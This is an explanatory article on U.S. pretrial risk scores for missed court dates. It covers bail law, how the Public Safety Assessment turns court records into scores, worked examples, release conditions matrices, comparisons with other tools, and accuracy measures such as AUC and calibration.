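# Pretrial risk scores for missed court dates: how they work, why they err, and whether they can justify denying bail

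## The bail decision and the risk of a missed court date

A pretrial risk score is a number that courts in the United States use to estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date, or to be arrested again, if released before trial. Courts use the score at the bail decision, soon after arrest, when a judge decides whether the defendant, who is still legally innocent, will wait for trial at home or in jail. Journalists and critics often call these tools algorithms, which is accurate but can mislead, because most are short point scales that involve no machine learning. Someone looks up a few facts about the defendant, adds the points and reads off a risk level.

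One outcome courts want to forecast is failure to appear (FTA). A released defendant fails to appear when they miss at least one hearing before the case ends, and the court responds, usually by issuing an arrest warrant.

### From arrest to release or jail

Police may hold someone they suspect of a crime until a neutral magistrate decides whether there is probable cause for the charge, a rule the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). At the first court appearance, a judge or magistrate then decides, without a jury, whether to release the person.

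The federal rules are the easiest to follow because Congress put them in one statute, the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which is now part of the United States Code's chapter *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024). A federal judge has four choices:

- release on a promise to return, or on a promise to pay a set sum after a missed date;
- release on conditions, such as a curfew, travel limits, drug treatment or regular reporting to an agency;
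- a hold of up to ten days, so that another authority can act against someone who was already on release, probation or parole, or who is not a citizen or permanent resident;
- detention until trial.

The judge must start with the mildest option and may add only the "least restrictive" conditions needed. If the prosecutor wants detention, the judge must hold a hearing at the defendant's first appearance unless either side asks for more time. The prosecutor can ordinarily get up to three days and the defendant up to five, not counting weekends and holidays, and the defendant stays in custody during the delay. At the hearing, defendants have a right to a lawyer and may testify and cross-examine witnesses, but the trial rules of evidence do not apply.

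State courts have traditionally relied on money bail. The judge names a sum, the defendant or a relative puts up that much in cash or property, and the court returns it if the defendant comes to every hearing. People without the cash can pay a commercial bondsman to provide it. People who can afford neither stay in jail, even though no judge has ordered their detention. Federal judges may not impose a financial condition that keeps a defendant in jail this way, but in state systems unaffordable bail has been the usual route to pretrial detention. *Defining Flight Risk* (Gouldin, 2018) cites an estimate that nine in ten felony defendants who spend the whole pretrial period in jail do so because they could not pay.

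Gouldin's example is Kalief Browder, whom New York police arrested at sixteen. The judge set bail at $3,000, which his family did not have. By the time they had raised it, an alleged probation violation ruled out release, and he spent three years in the Rikers Island jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before prosecutors dropped the charges. Shorter stays also do damage. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, from the research non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), lists strained family ties, trouble at work and pressure to plead guilty regardless of innocence.

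In courts that use a risk score, the judge typically sees it alongside the criminal record, the facts of the case and the lawyers' arguments. Many courts also have a release conditions matrix, a local policy table that turns scores into recommended conditions, but the judge makes the final decision.

### Two grounds for detention, two standards of proof

Judges may jail a defendant before trial if they expect the person to miss court or harm somebody. Threats to witnesses can also justify detention. The risk of a missed court date is a much older ground for detention than danger. In *Stack v. Boyle* (1951), the Supreme Court held that bail is "excessive" under the Eighth Amendment if it exceeds an amount reasonably calculated to secure the defendant's presence. The trial court had set bail based on the charge alone, and the justices wanted an amount based on the individual defendant.

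Congress added danger as a federal ground for denying bail in 1984. Anthony Salerno, whom prosecutors described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three. The majority treated such detention as regulation rather than punishment, and relied on the law's safeguards, which included serious charges, a full hearing, and proof by clear and convincing evidence. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that "in our society liberty is the norm" and detention the limited exception. Justice Marshall dissented, writing that jailing people for crimes they might commit was "consistent with the usages of tyranny".

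The defendants in *Salerno* conceded that courts may detain people to prevent flight. The appeals court that had struck down the danger provision also thought this plainly permissible, since it serves to bring the accused to trial. So the justices had no reason to consider how likely flight must be before jail is justified. They did keep part of *Stack*, the rule that if the government's only aim is to prevent flight, a court must set bail at a sum designed to achieve that "and no more".

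The federal test for both grounds is the same. A judge may order detention only after finding that no condition or combination of conditions will "reasonably assure" the defendant's appearance and the safety of others. The Justice Department's archived manual for prosecutors, *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings*, cites an appeals court ruling that conditions need not guarantee appearance. A judge may therefore release a defendant who might miss a court date, but Congress set no numerical limit on that risk.

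The statute explicitly requires clear and convincing evidence of danger. It sets no standard for non-appearance, so courts have used preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Lessnick (2022), in *Pretrial Detention by a Preponderance*, argues that this lower standard is probably unconstitutional and also misreads the statute, because the legislative history shows that Congress meant to treat the two grounds alike. The obvious reply is that Congress wrote the higher standard into a sentence about safety and left appearance out of it. For now, non-appearance, the ground an FTA score bears on, is the easier one for a federal prosecutor to prove.

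"More likely than not" applies to the judge's finding that no available condition would reasonably assure appearance. The defendant need not be more than 50% likely to miss court. A judge could be fairly sure of that finding about someone with a 30% chance of missing a hearing, or could reject it for someone with a 60% chance who would come to court if given a curfew and weekly check-ins.

State law varies. Indiana judges apply the preponderance standard when they decide whether a risk of non-appearance rules out release on a simple promise, while Illinois has recently raised the burden on prosecutors. Some tools and some judges also treat flight and danger as a single risk. Gouldin (2016), in *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness*, warns that this may lead judges to overestimate both risks, and points out that the conditions that deter flight differ from those that control danger.

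### Flight and the ordinary missed hearing

The first ground also blurs two risks, that a person will flee and that they will miss a court date. Under the federal statute, a prosecutor can obtain a detention hearing by pointing to "a serious risk that such person will flee". At the hearing, the question is whether the person will appear "as required". Congress defined neither phrase, and lawyers and judges commonly say "flight risk" when they mean any risk of a missed date.

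Gouldin separates three kinds of behaviour. In true flight, the defendant leaves the jurisdiction. Local absconders stay in the area but actively and persistently avoid the court. The remaining cases are "low-cost" non-appearances, where the defendant also stays in the area but the absence is easier to prevent and cheaper to put right. Flight in the ordinary sense means deliberately evading prosecution, so it includes the first two kinds but not missing court because you could not get the morning off work.

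In the best-known national figures, which cover felony defendants released in large urban counties in 2009, 83% came to every hearing. Of the 17% who missed at least one, most were back in court within a year, but 3% of all those released were still missing then. Government statisticians call the 3% "fugitives", but the label depends only on elapsed time, and some of them may never have left town. Even if all of them were evading prosecution, they made up about one in six of the people who missed a date. The 3% is a rough guide to evasion, because it leaves out people who deliberately evaded court but were caught within months.

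According to Gouldin, none of the risk tools in use when she wrote measured flight. Developers trained and tested them on any recorded failure to appear. She suggests they did so because these data are easy to get, since courts routinely log missed hearings but hardly anyone records who fled, and because a broad outcome is easier to forecast than a rare one, which lets developers report better results. The records also vary between courts. Some record a failure to appear as soon as a defendant is absent, while others telephone the family, offer another date, and record one only if a warrant is eventually issued.

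The law and the tools therefore differ in two ways. The traditional legal concern is with people who flee, while the scores cover people who miss a hearing for any reason. These groups may differ quite a lot, since flight usually takes money and many people who miss court have little. Gouldin argues that a very high failure-to-appear score should not be read as a sign of flight risk, because the two differ in kind and not just in degree. The statutory question also concerns what would happen under the best available release conditions, but a defendant's score is the same whether the judge is considering a simple promise to appear or an ankle monitor.

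### A made-up example

Suppose a county gives each of 100 defendants a **risk score**, labels the 20 with the highest scores "high risk", and then releases all 100. If 15 of them miss a hearing, the **base rate**, the share of the whole group with the outcome, is 15%.

| Label | Missed a hearing | Came to every hearing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Not high risk | 9 | 71 | 80 |
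| Everyone | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The score has some value, since people labelled high risk missed court at a rate of 30%, twice the base rate, against 11% for everyone else. But 14 of the 20 people with that label came to every hearing. They are **false positives**, people labelled high risk who would attend if released. If the county had jailed all 20, it would have stopped six people from missing court and locked up 14 who would have attended anyway. It also couldn't have told the two groups apart, because the 14 could be identified only by releasing everybody.

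Missing a court date is different from fleeing. In the 2009 felony figures, about one in six of the people who missed court stayed away for a year. At that rate, only one of the six who missed court among those 20 high-risk defendants would still be missing after a year. The other five would have come back or been found.

### From the Manhattan Bail Project to the PSA

Scoring defendants began as a way to get poor people out of jail. In 1961 the Vera Foundation, later the Vera Institute of Justice, started the Manhattan Bail Project. Its staff interviewed arrested people about their jobs, homes and families, and recommended those with strong local ties for release without bail. Congress then passed the Bail Reform Act of 1966, whose stated purpose was that nobody should "needlessly be detained" because of their financial status. The act also changed the title of the relevant chapter of federal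 law from "Bail" to "Release". Statutes still require many judges to weigh factors that derive from Vera's early tools, such as family ties, employment and length of residence.

A second wave of reform in the 1980s let courts detain defendants they considered dangerous. The third, which began in the early 2000s, combined a campaign against money bail with one for statistical prediction. Many reformers hoped that judges who had a reliable estimate of risk would stop using cash bail in its place. In 2013 the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, complained that courts without such tools freed too many high-risk defendants and held too many low-risk ones. It responded with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Researchers built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from APPR,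 the organisation that helps courts adopt it.

The PSA has separate scales for failure to appear (FTA), new arrest and new violent arrest. The FTA scale runs from 1, the lowest risk, to 6. To save money, the PSA's designers dropped the interview, including the questions about family, work and home on which the Manhattan project had relied. The tool uses only the defendant's age, the current charge and the official record, including past missed hearings. Legislators had picked factors that they thought would tie a person to a place or tempt them to leave, whereas developers of modern tools look for whatever correlates with missed hearings in the data, whether or not there is a causal explanation.

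### How widely courts use the tools, and what has changed in bail law

Pretrial tools spread quickly. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green 2020), a critical study, reports that a quarter of people in the United States lived in a jurisdiction with a pretrial tool in 2017, up from a tenth four years earlier. A 2019 scan of 91 jurisdictions found that more than two-thirds had one. These counts are now old, and the scan did not cover every jurisdiction. For the PSA alone, APPR lists statewide use in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, along with many counties elsewhere, and reports hundreds of thousands of assessments a year.

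Politics has since shifted back toward money bail. On August 25, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "cashless bail", meaning release without any payment. The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to list states and localities that had "substantially eliminated" cash bail for crimes posing a clear threat to public safety, and told agencies to identify federal funds that they could suspend or end. Law360 reported that a separate order the same day dealt with the District of Columbia.

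The list is based on whether cash bail remains available, so using risk scores does not by itself put a jurisdiction on it. In practice, some places that use risk scores have also limited cash bail. New Jersey replaced most money bail with a system built around risk assessment. *White House to halt federal funds to jurisdictions using cashless bail*, a briefing from the National Association of Counties (NACo), includes New Jersey, New Mexico and Washington, D.C. among the places that have severely limited cash bail. Only Illinois has abolished it, as Tuquero (2025) noted for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

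Just before signing the order, Trump said of people released without cash bail, "You never see the person again," according to AP's *Details on President Trump's order aimed at ending cashless bail nationwide* (2025). In the 2009 figures, 83% of released felony defendants attended every hearing and 3% were still missing after a year. Those figures include people who paid bail, so they don't measure cashless release alone, but the remark is still a poor description of released defendants in general.

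Illinois is the main test of ending cash bail. Its Pretrial Fairness Act, in force since September 2023, ended money bail, narrowed the cases in which prosecutors can seek detention and raised their burden of proof. Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*, report that average jail populations fell in the first year by 14% in Cook and other urban counties and by 25% in rural ones. By July 2025 they had risen considerably again, though the statewide total was still below its level before the Act. At the third anniversary in September 2026, the Coalition to End Money Bond, a campaign group, stressed in *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) that fewer people are in jail before trial and that judges spend longer on each case. Tabor and Kapoor (2026), writing for the think tank Illinois Policy in *Three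 things to know three years later*, stressed that new charges rose in Cook County while crime fell nationally. A county-wide rise in charges does not by itself show that the bail law caused it, and neither jail counts nor new charges measure how many people missed court.

Elsewhere the direction is mixed. The Vera Institute of Justice's *State-Level Criminal Justice Progress in 2026* counts 425 reform laws across the states and Washington, D.C. that year, alongside "significant rollbacks", but the tally covers all of criminal justice, not just bail. Connecticut's legislature restricted money bail for misdemeanours in 2017, but Whiting (2026), in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*, reported in November that researchers had found no change in the state's pretrial detention rates nine years later.

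## How a court record becomes a score

To produce a PSA score after an arrest, staff at the jail, the court or a pretrial agency look the person up in local, state and national databases and fill in nine factors, such as whether another charge is pending. Software then adds up the points. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) tells staff to leave out juvenile history and anything the person says in an interview, and not to produce a score if the statewide or national criminal-history database is down.

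### Which absences count

Past failures to appear carry more weight in the FTA score than any other factor. An absence counts if the hearing came before the case ended, the charge could have led to jail or prison, and the court responded with an action such as issuing a summons or a bench warrant (a judge's order to arrest the person). Missed hearings about unpaid fines or probation do not count, nor do absences after which the judge only set a new date.

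Once the court has acted, the reason for the absence makes almost no difference. Under the manual, an absence counts even if the defendant says they were in hospital and physically unable to attend, although staff can tell the judge about it. It also counts if the court mailed a summons, has no record that it arrived, and issued a warrant when nobody came. If a judge withdraws the warrant, the absence is dropped only if the withdrawal came on the same day, so it still counts against someone who clears up a mistake the next morning. It also counts if the court later dismisses the case. The main exception is for people who were in jail or prison at the time, if the records confirm it.

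The rules are strict because APPR wants every court to use the same definitions as the PSA's researchers. If one county excluded absences caused by hospital stays and another did not, the same score would mean different things in each. Fixed rules also spare staff from deciding whose excuse to believe. However, a person may get points for an absence that is weak evidence about whether they will come next time, and the judge can discount that absence only if somebody brings up the reason for it.

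Staff count a missed hearing once per case, however many charges or warrants it involves. A person who misses one hearing for two separate cases therefore gets two failures to appear, even if the judge issues a single warrant. The 2022 edition of APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual* clarified this rule. According to the manual's announcement, courts that had already tested the PSA on local data may keep the rules of the 2020 edition, so courts may count differently.

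Courts also differ in how they record missed dates. *Failures to Appear*, a page on a campaign website, reports that some courts record a late arrival as a failure to appear, and that jurisdictions differ on whether five missed dates in one case count as five failures or one. APPR has no control over these differences, though it can standardise how staff read the resulting records.

### Longer cases give more chances to miss

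Because the PSA forecasts at least one missed hearing, the probability grows with the number of hearings. If someone has the same chance *p* of missing each hearing, and one absence has no bearing on the next, their chance of missing at least one of *n* hearings is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A defendant with a 5% chance of missing each hearing has a 14% chance of missing at least one if the case takes 3 hearings. An equally reliable defendant whose case takes 12 hearings has a 46% chance.

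Real absences are unlikely to be independent, since some people miss court far more often than others. Suppose half of a group never misses a hearing and the other half misses 10% of them, for the same 5% average. Over 12 hearings, 36% of the group would miss at least one. That is lower than the 46% for independent absences, but more than twice the figure for 3 hearings.

None of the PSA's nine factors measures how many hearings a defendant will have. All else equal, a court that needs twice as many hearings to finish a case will record more missed hearings at every score. The number of hearings in past cases also affects the score, because past failures to appear add points. Someone whose earlier cases took 12 hearings had many more chances to miss one than someone whose cases took 3.

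### The four factors in the FTA score

Only four of the nine factors enter the FTA score. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points:

| Factor | Answer | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | Yes | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | Yes | 1 |
| Failure to appear in the past two years | One | 2 |
| Failure to appear in the past two years | Two or more | 4 |
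| Failure to appear more than two years ago | Yes | 1 |

All other answers earn nothing. The software then converts the total to the final score:

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTA score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Past failures to appear account for up to five of the seven points, so someone with none on record cannot score above 3. To reach 6, a person needs a pending charge, a conviction, at least two recent failures to appear and an older one. The FTA score does not depend on age or the current charge, which matter on the PSA's other scales, so a person accused of shoplifting and a person accused of murder get the same score if their records match.

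The other two factors are convictions and pending charges. A misdemeanour conviction still counts if the legislature has since downgraded the offence to an infraction. A charge counts as pending while the case is on hold for a ruling on whether the defendant is mentally fit to stand trial.

A single missed hearing can also add points twice, because some states let prosecutors charge it as a new crime, often called bail jumping. If they do, the original charge counts as a "pending charge", which adds one point to the two for the absence. A person with an otherwise clean record then has three points and a score of 4. If the police arrest the same person on the warrant alone, with no new charge, that person has two points and a score of 3.

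### A worked example

Suppose the police arrest a 30-year-old woman on a non-violent charge. She has one old misdemeanour conviction, for which she served no time. Ten months ago she had two cases listed before the same judge on the same morning, and she did not appear. The court has since dismissed both cases.

| Her record | Points | FTA score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conviction, no missed day | 1 | 2 |
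| Conviction, one missed day with one case listed | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 |
| Conviction, one missed day with two cases listed | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 |
| Conviction, the same missed day more than two years ago | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |

Her score is 5. It would have been 4 for the same behavior if only one of her cases had been scheduled that morning. If she was in hospital, her score would have been 2 under a rule that excused the absence.

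The PSA already has a factor for pending charges, which weakens the argument that the double count is justified because people with two open cases are riskier than people with one. In her case, the second failure also adds two points even though both cases have closed. In fourteen months, if she stays out of trouble, the two failures from that morning will add only one point in total, because older failures add one point however many there are.

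### Where the factors and weights came from

Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp built the PSA under contract to the Arnold foundation, according to a 2019 Stanford Law School factsheet. Preliminary research began in 2011, and they finished the tool in 2013. They drew on records that others had already used to build or test pretrial tools. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* lists nine datasets. Seven came from states (Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Maine, Ohio and Virginia) and covered 189 counties and cities. The other two came from the federal system and covered all 94 federal court districts. The cases date from October 2001 to December 2011.

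These places make up the "roughly 300 jurisdictions" in descriptions of the PSA. They are less varied than one might expect from that number. Kentucky's 120 counties account for nearly two-thirds of the state and local jurisdictions. Maine contributed three counties, and the state courts of California, Texas and New York contributed none.

Descriptions of the PSA give two sizes for the data, 1.5 million cases and about 750,000, and both are correct. The nine datasets held 1,515,051 cases, but the researchers used only the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point before trial, because a person who stays in jail throughout has no chance to miss court. APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* adds that some of the discarded cases had incomplete data. The smaller figure is the right measure of how much evidence supports the points. APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment*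 (2021) reports that the researchers then tested the finished tool on roughly 500,000 further cases from a different mix of places.

Dropping the detained defendants means the data can't show how they would have behaved if released, a problem statisticians call selective labels. If judges in those years mostly released people they had some reason to trust, the points describe that group best.

The datasets contained 960 possible risk factors. The researchers pooled results across the datasets, tested factors one at a time and in combination, and kept the nine strongest predictors of the three outcomes. The rates of missed court dates and new arrests were "5 percent or more" higher when one of the nine was present. The document does not specify whether that means percentage points. If it does, a 20% rate would rise to at least 25%, but a relative increase of 5 percent would raise it only to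 21%.

The candidate predictors included answers to interview questions about work, housing, family, drug use and mental health. According to the Stanford factsheet, these answers did not improve the predictions, which gave the designers a statistical reason as well as a financial one to drop the interview. Housing and work may still influence whether people come to court. The answers may have added nothing because they overlap with what the court record already contains.

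To set the points, the researchers used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance of missing court is odds of 0.25. For four factors the model is:

log(odds of missing court) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + *b*<sub>4</sub>*x*<sub>4</sub>

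Each *x* is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent. A factor with three possible answers, such as recent failures, needs two *x* terms. The computer finds the values of *b* that best fit the data. Raising *e* to the power of a factor's *b* gives its odds ratio, the number by which the factor multiplies the odds when the other factors stay the same. Lowenkamp told the Stanford group that the weights came from these odds ratios, which the team rounded to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in new places.

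Rounding and adding points makes the result less precise than the regression's. In the regression, two factors with odds ratios of 1.5 and 2 together triple the odds, and the model can estimate a probability for every combination of answers. The PSA adds points instead, and its conversion table then merges some totals. The 24 possible combinations of answers on the FTA scale end up in six groups, which rank defendants only roughly.

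The regression was run once, and the tool does not learn from new cases. APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids courts to alter the factors or the points. It also "strictly" prohibits scoring by hand, which invites mistakes even though the arithmetic is simple. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* requires courts that write their own software to run it through 200 test cases before using it. These rules guard against arithmetic errors, but not against a wrong entry in a court database or a faulty link between that database and the scoring program.

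### What a score of 5 means

The scores from 1 to 6 are ranks. In the development data, 40% of people with a 6 missed court, compared with 10% of those with a 1, so a 6 does not mean a 60% chance of missing court or six times the risk of a 1. To turn a score into a rate, someone has to follow released defendants and count how many with each score miss a hearing. The rate varies by place. Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) gives a rate of 47% for a score of 5, based on cases that closed between 2023 and 2025, compared with 35% in the development data.

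Montana's defendants may differ from those in the older data, its cases may take more hearings, or its judges may issue warrants more quickly. The score is the same under all three explanations. A court that adopts the PSA does not know its own rates until it has collected data for a while. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* suggests that it might look to the development and validation figures until then. The court's first policy for defendants who score 5 may therefore depend on outcomes for defendants in other states more than a decade ago.

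### From scores to release conditions

The release conditions matrix has two parts. A grid matches each pair of scores, one for failure to appear and one for new arrest, to a release level. A second table lists the conditions at each level. Montana's version, in force since March 2026, has three levels:

| FTA score | New arrest 1 | New arrest 2 | New arrest 3 | New arrest 4 | New arrest 5 | New arrest 6 |
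| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 | – |
| 3 | – | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 4 | – | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 5 | – | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| 6 | – | – | – | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |

The blank cells are pairs of scores that cannot occur, because the two scales share several factors. For instance, someone with the pending charge, conviction and recent failures to appear needed for an FTA score of 6 already has enough points for a 4 on the new-arrest scale.

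At Level 1 the defendant must attend court, obey the law, stay in touch with their lawyer and not leave the state without permission. They also receive court reminders. Level 2 adds a check-in with a case manager at least once a month, and Level 3 increases this to at least twice a month. At Levels 2 and 3 the judge can also order conditions such as drug testing or electronic monitoring.

The woman in the example has an FTA score of 5. The morning she missed also counts on the new-arrest scale, where her two recent failures to appear add two points and her misdemeanour conviction adds one, giving her a score of 3. Montana's grid puts her at Level 2. If only one case had been listed that morning, her FTA score would have been 4 and her new-arrest score 2, which would have put her at Level 1 with no check-ins.

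A local committee, not a formula, sets the boundaries between levels in the grid. It usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and jail staff, and it has to consider what the county can pay for. Montana's document states that its levels reflect how an advisory committee allocated pretrial resources. A person who scores 3 on both scales gets Level 1 in Montana but Level 2 in the Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix*, although Boone County's figures show fewer new arrests at that score than Montana's do.

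The first courts to use the PSA paired it with a "Decision Making Framework", which matched scores and charges to a recommended pretrial decision. Arnold Ventures replaced this with the release conditions matrix in 2018. In *Responsible Use of the PSA*, APPR now tells courts to keep detention and money bail out of the matrix, and advises against colouring the high-scoring cells red or orange. APPR argues that state and federal law determine whether a court may detain someone, and that detention requires a hearing, so the judge should use the matrix only after deciding to release the person. APPR also prefers to call the listed conditions "presumptive" instead of recommended, since the judge may know things about the person that the score leaves out.

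This limit is weaker in practice than on paper because judges have already seen the scores when they decide whether to release or detain, and courts don't always follow the guidance. In Montana's matrix, an FTA score of 6 always leads to Level 3, where judges can require secured money bail except for minor offences. Defendants who can't pay it stay in jail, even though the word "detention" doesn't appear in the matrix.

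APPR also objects to "bump-ups", which automatically move a person to a stricter level because of the charge or another fixed criterion. It argues that they undermine the research behind the scores. Montana uses them for repeat drunk driving and for assaults on a partner or family member, and a matrix from the City of New Orleans adds a level for anyone with the PSA's violence flag. The courts have some justification, because APPR acknowledges in its guide that the scores predict only the general likelihood of a new offence, or of a violent one, and not domestic violence or drunk driving specifically. That limitation is a reason to add conditions aimed at a particular danger, such as an order to stay away from the victim, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the person will come to court.

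### Other tools and what they predict

Earlier tools built on data from several jurisdictions combined missed court dates and new arrests into one score. The PSA introduced a separate FTA score, but several tools that courts use alongside or instead of it still produce a combined one.

| Tool | Main inputs | Outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSA, FTA scale | Past failures to appear, convictions, pending charge | Missed court | 1 to 6 |
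| VPRAI-R (Virginia) | Criminal record, charge, past failures to appear, unemployment, drug history | Missed court, new arrest or technical violation | Level 1 to 6 |
| PTRA (federal) | Criminal history, age, education, employment | Missed court, new arrest or technical violation | Category 1 to 5 |
| New York City release assessment | Past missed dates, convictions, open cases, time at address | Missed court | 0 to 25, higher is better |
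| COMPAS pretrial scale | Charges, arrests, past pretrial failures, housing, work, drug use | Missed court or new felony arrest | 1 to 10 |

The Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument–Revised (VPRAI-R) combines several kinds of failure into one outcome, which can obscure how many people missed court. It turns eight factors into a total from 0 to 14 and then into a level from 1 to 6. In *Validation of the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument–Revised in Palm Beach County*, Copp, Blomberg and colleagues (2019) followed 11,269 people released by the Florida county. About 13.5% failed: 4.6% missed court, 1.8% had a new arrest in the county and 7.2% committed a technical violation, which means breaking a condition of supervised release. Technical violations made up more than half of these failures. Gouldin's complaint about mixing flight with danger applies here, with technical violations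 added to the mix. Only people under supervision can commit a technical violation, so a county that supervises more people can record more failures without any change in attendance.

The VPRAI-R also counts unemployment, which the PSA's designers left out. In Palm Beach County, unemployment still predicted failure after Copp and colleagues controlled for the tool's other factors. This does not flatly contradict the PSA research, because most failures there were technical violations, and a factor can be statistically significant while barely improving forecasts. The VPRAI-R is more lenient about past missed court dates, counting them only when there are two or more, whereas the PSA adds two points for a single recent one.

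Colorado's tool has included personal details such as whether the defendant has a phone, owns or rents a home, and has had mental health treatment, according to a comparison in *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* (Petis, 2023). The PSA's researchers drew on the same Colorado data but left all of these items out of the final tool.

Federal pretrial officers use the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA) when they advise a judge on release. U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Risk Assessment* describes the tool's outcome as failure to appear, new arrests or technical violations that may lead a court to revoke release. Including technical violations fits poorly with the federal statute's two grounds for detention, non-appearance and danger, since a broken curfew may have little to do with either. An article from the American Bar Association lists age, education, employment and criminal history among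 the inputs, and says that much about the tool's development, use and validation is still unknown.

New York City's release assessment most resembles the PSA's FTA scale, since it forecasts only missed court dates. Its scoring is reversed, so a higher score means a lower predicted risk of missing court. It also gives credit for time at the same address, a holdover from the Manhattan Bail Project.

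COMPAS, a commercial product from equivant, is best known for a dispute over racial bias in its scale for predicting reoffending. Its separate pretrial scale gives defendants a number from 1 to 10 based on which tenth of a comparison group their raw score falls in. A defendant with a 7 has a raw score higher than roughly 60% of that group and lower than roughly 30%. If equivant used a comparison group with longer criminal records, the same defendant would get a lower number, even though their chance of coming to court hadn't changed.

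## How accurate the scores are, for a population and for one person

A rank such as a 7 on COMPAS or a 5 on the PSA is useful only if people with higher ranks miss court more often. Researchers test this with a validation study, in which they score defendants who were released before trial and count how many at each score missed a hearing. Like the PSA's development data, a validation study leaves out everyone who stayed in jail.

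Researchers check whether people who miss court tend to have higher scores than people who attend, and how often people with a particular score miss court. A tool can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### AUC: how well a score ranks people

The usual measure of how well scores rank people by risk is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who attended every hearing, with ties counted as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

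In the made-up county from earlier, 15 of the 100 defendants missed a hearing and 85 did not, which makes 15 × 85 = 1,275 possible pairs.

- In 6 × 71 = 426 pairs, only the person who missed court has the "high risk" label.
- In 9 × 14 = 126 pairs, only the person who attended has it.
- In the other 723 pairs, both people have the same label.

The AUC is (426 + 723/2) / 1,275, or 0.62.

The AUC measures how well a score ranks pairs of people in which one missed court and the other did not, so an AUC of 0.64 does not mean "64% accurate", as people sometimes read it. If the made-up county predicts that its 20 high-risk defendants will miss court and the other 80 will attend, it is right about 77 people out of 100, although its AUC is 0.62. If it predicts that everyone will attend, it is right about 85, but its AUC is only 0.5 because it ranks nobody as riskier than anyone else. A judge has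 to decide about one defendant at a time, without knowing whether that person will miss court.

### Calibration: how often people with a given score miss court

Calibration is how closely the predicted rate for a score matches the actual rate among people with that score. If a county tells its judges that 35% of people who score 5 miss court, and about 35% do, its figure is well calibrated.

A score can be well calibrated but rank people poorly, or the reverse. The made-up county could give every defendant a 15% chance of missing court, which would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. If a county doubled all its predicted rates, the AUC would stay the same but every rate would be wrong. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on inconsistency in these tools, therefore recommends AUC only when the aim is to rank people.

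For the PSA, the predicted rates come from the development data or a court's own records. Researchers also use "calibration" to mean that defendants from different groups, such as Black and white defendants, miss court equally often when they have the same score. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, very few validation studies report formal calibration measures. But most PSA studies publish the rate of missed court dates at each score, which is enough for a rough check.

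### The New Mexico validation

One of the most recent studies comes from the University of New Mexico. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, tested the PSA on 10,871 felony cases from two of the state's judicial districts. They found an AUC of 0.713 for the FTA scale and these rates of attendance:

| FTA score | People | Attended every hearing | Missed court (approximate number) |
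| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,875 | 90.0% | 287 |
| 2 | 3,069 | 83.2% | 516 |
| 3 | 2,013 | 72.8% | 548 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 63.3% | 440 |
| 5 | 1,004 | 50.0% | 502 |
| 6 | 710 | 48.5% | 366 |

Attendance falls with each increase in score, and people who scored 6 missed court about five times as often as people who scored 1. The difference between 5 and 6 is too small to distinguish from random variation, so in these districts the two scores indicated about the same risk.

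Based on these counts, the person who missed court had the higher score in about 62% of the pairs behind the AUC. The two had the same score in 16%, and the person who attended had the higher score in 21%.

The sample has serious gaps. The researchers received 53,268 cases from six districts and had to exclude 79.6% of them, mostly because the data were incomplete or unreliable. Jail release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and some of the available logs were handwritten or badly scanned. Three-quarters of the remaining cases came from a single district. The records of missed hearings were much more reliable. When the researchers looked cases up by hand, their findings matched the court's database 99% of the time.

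The sample may also include people who stayed in jail. It was meant to cover only people released before trial, but the study's description of it lists just 83.4% as released. If the other 16.6% stayed in jail, released people attended court less often than the table suggests.

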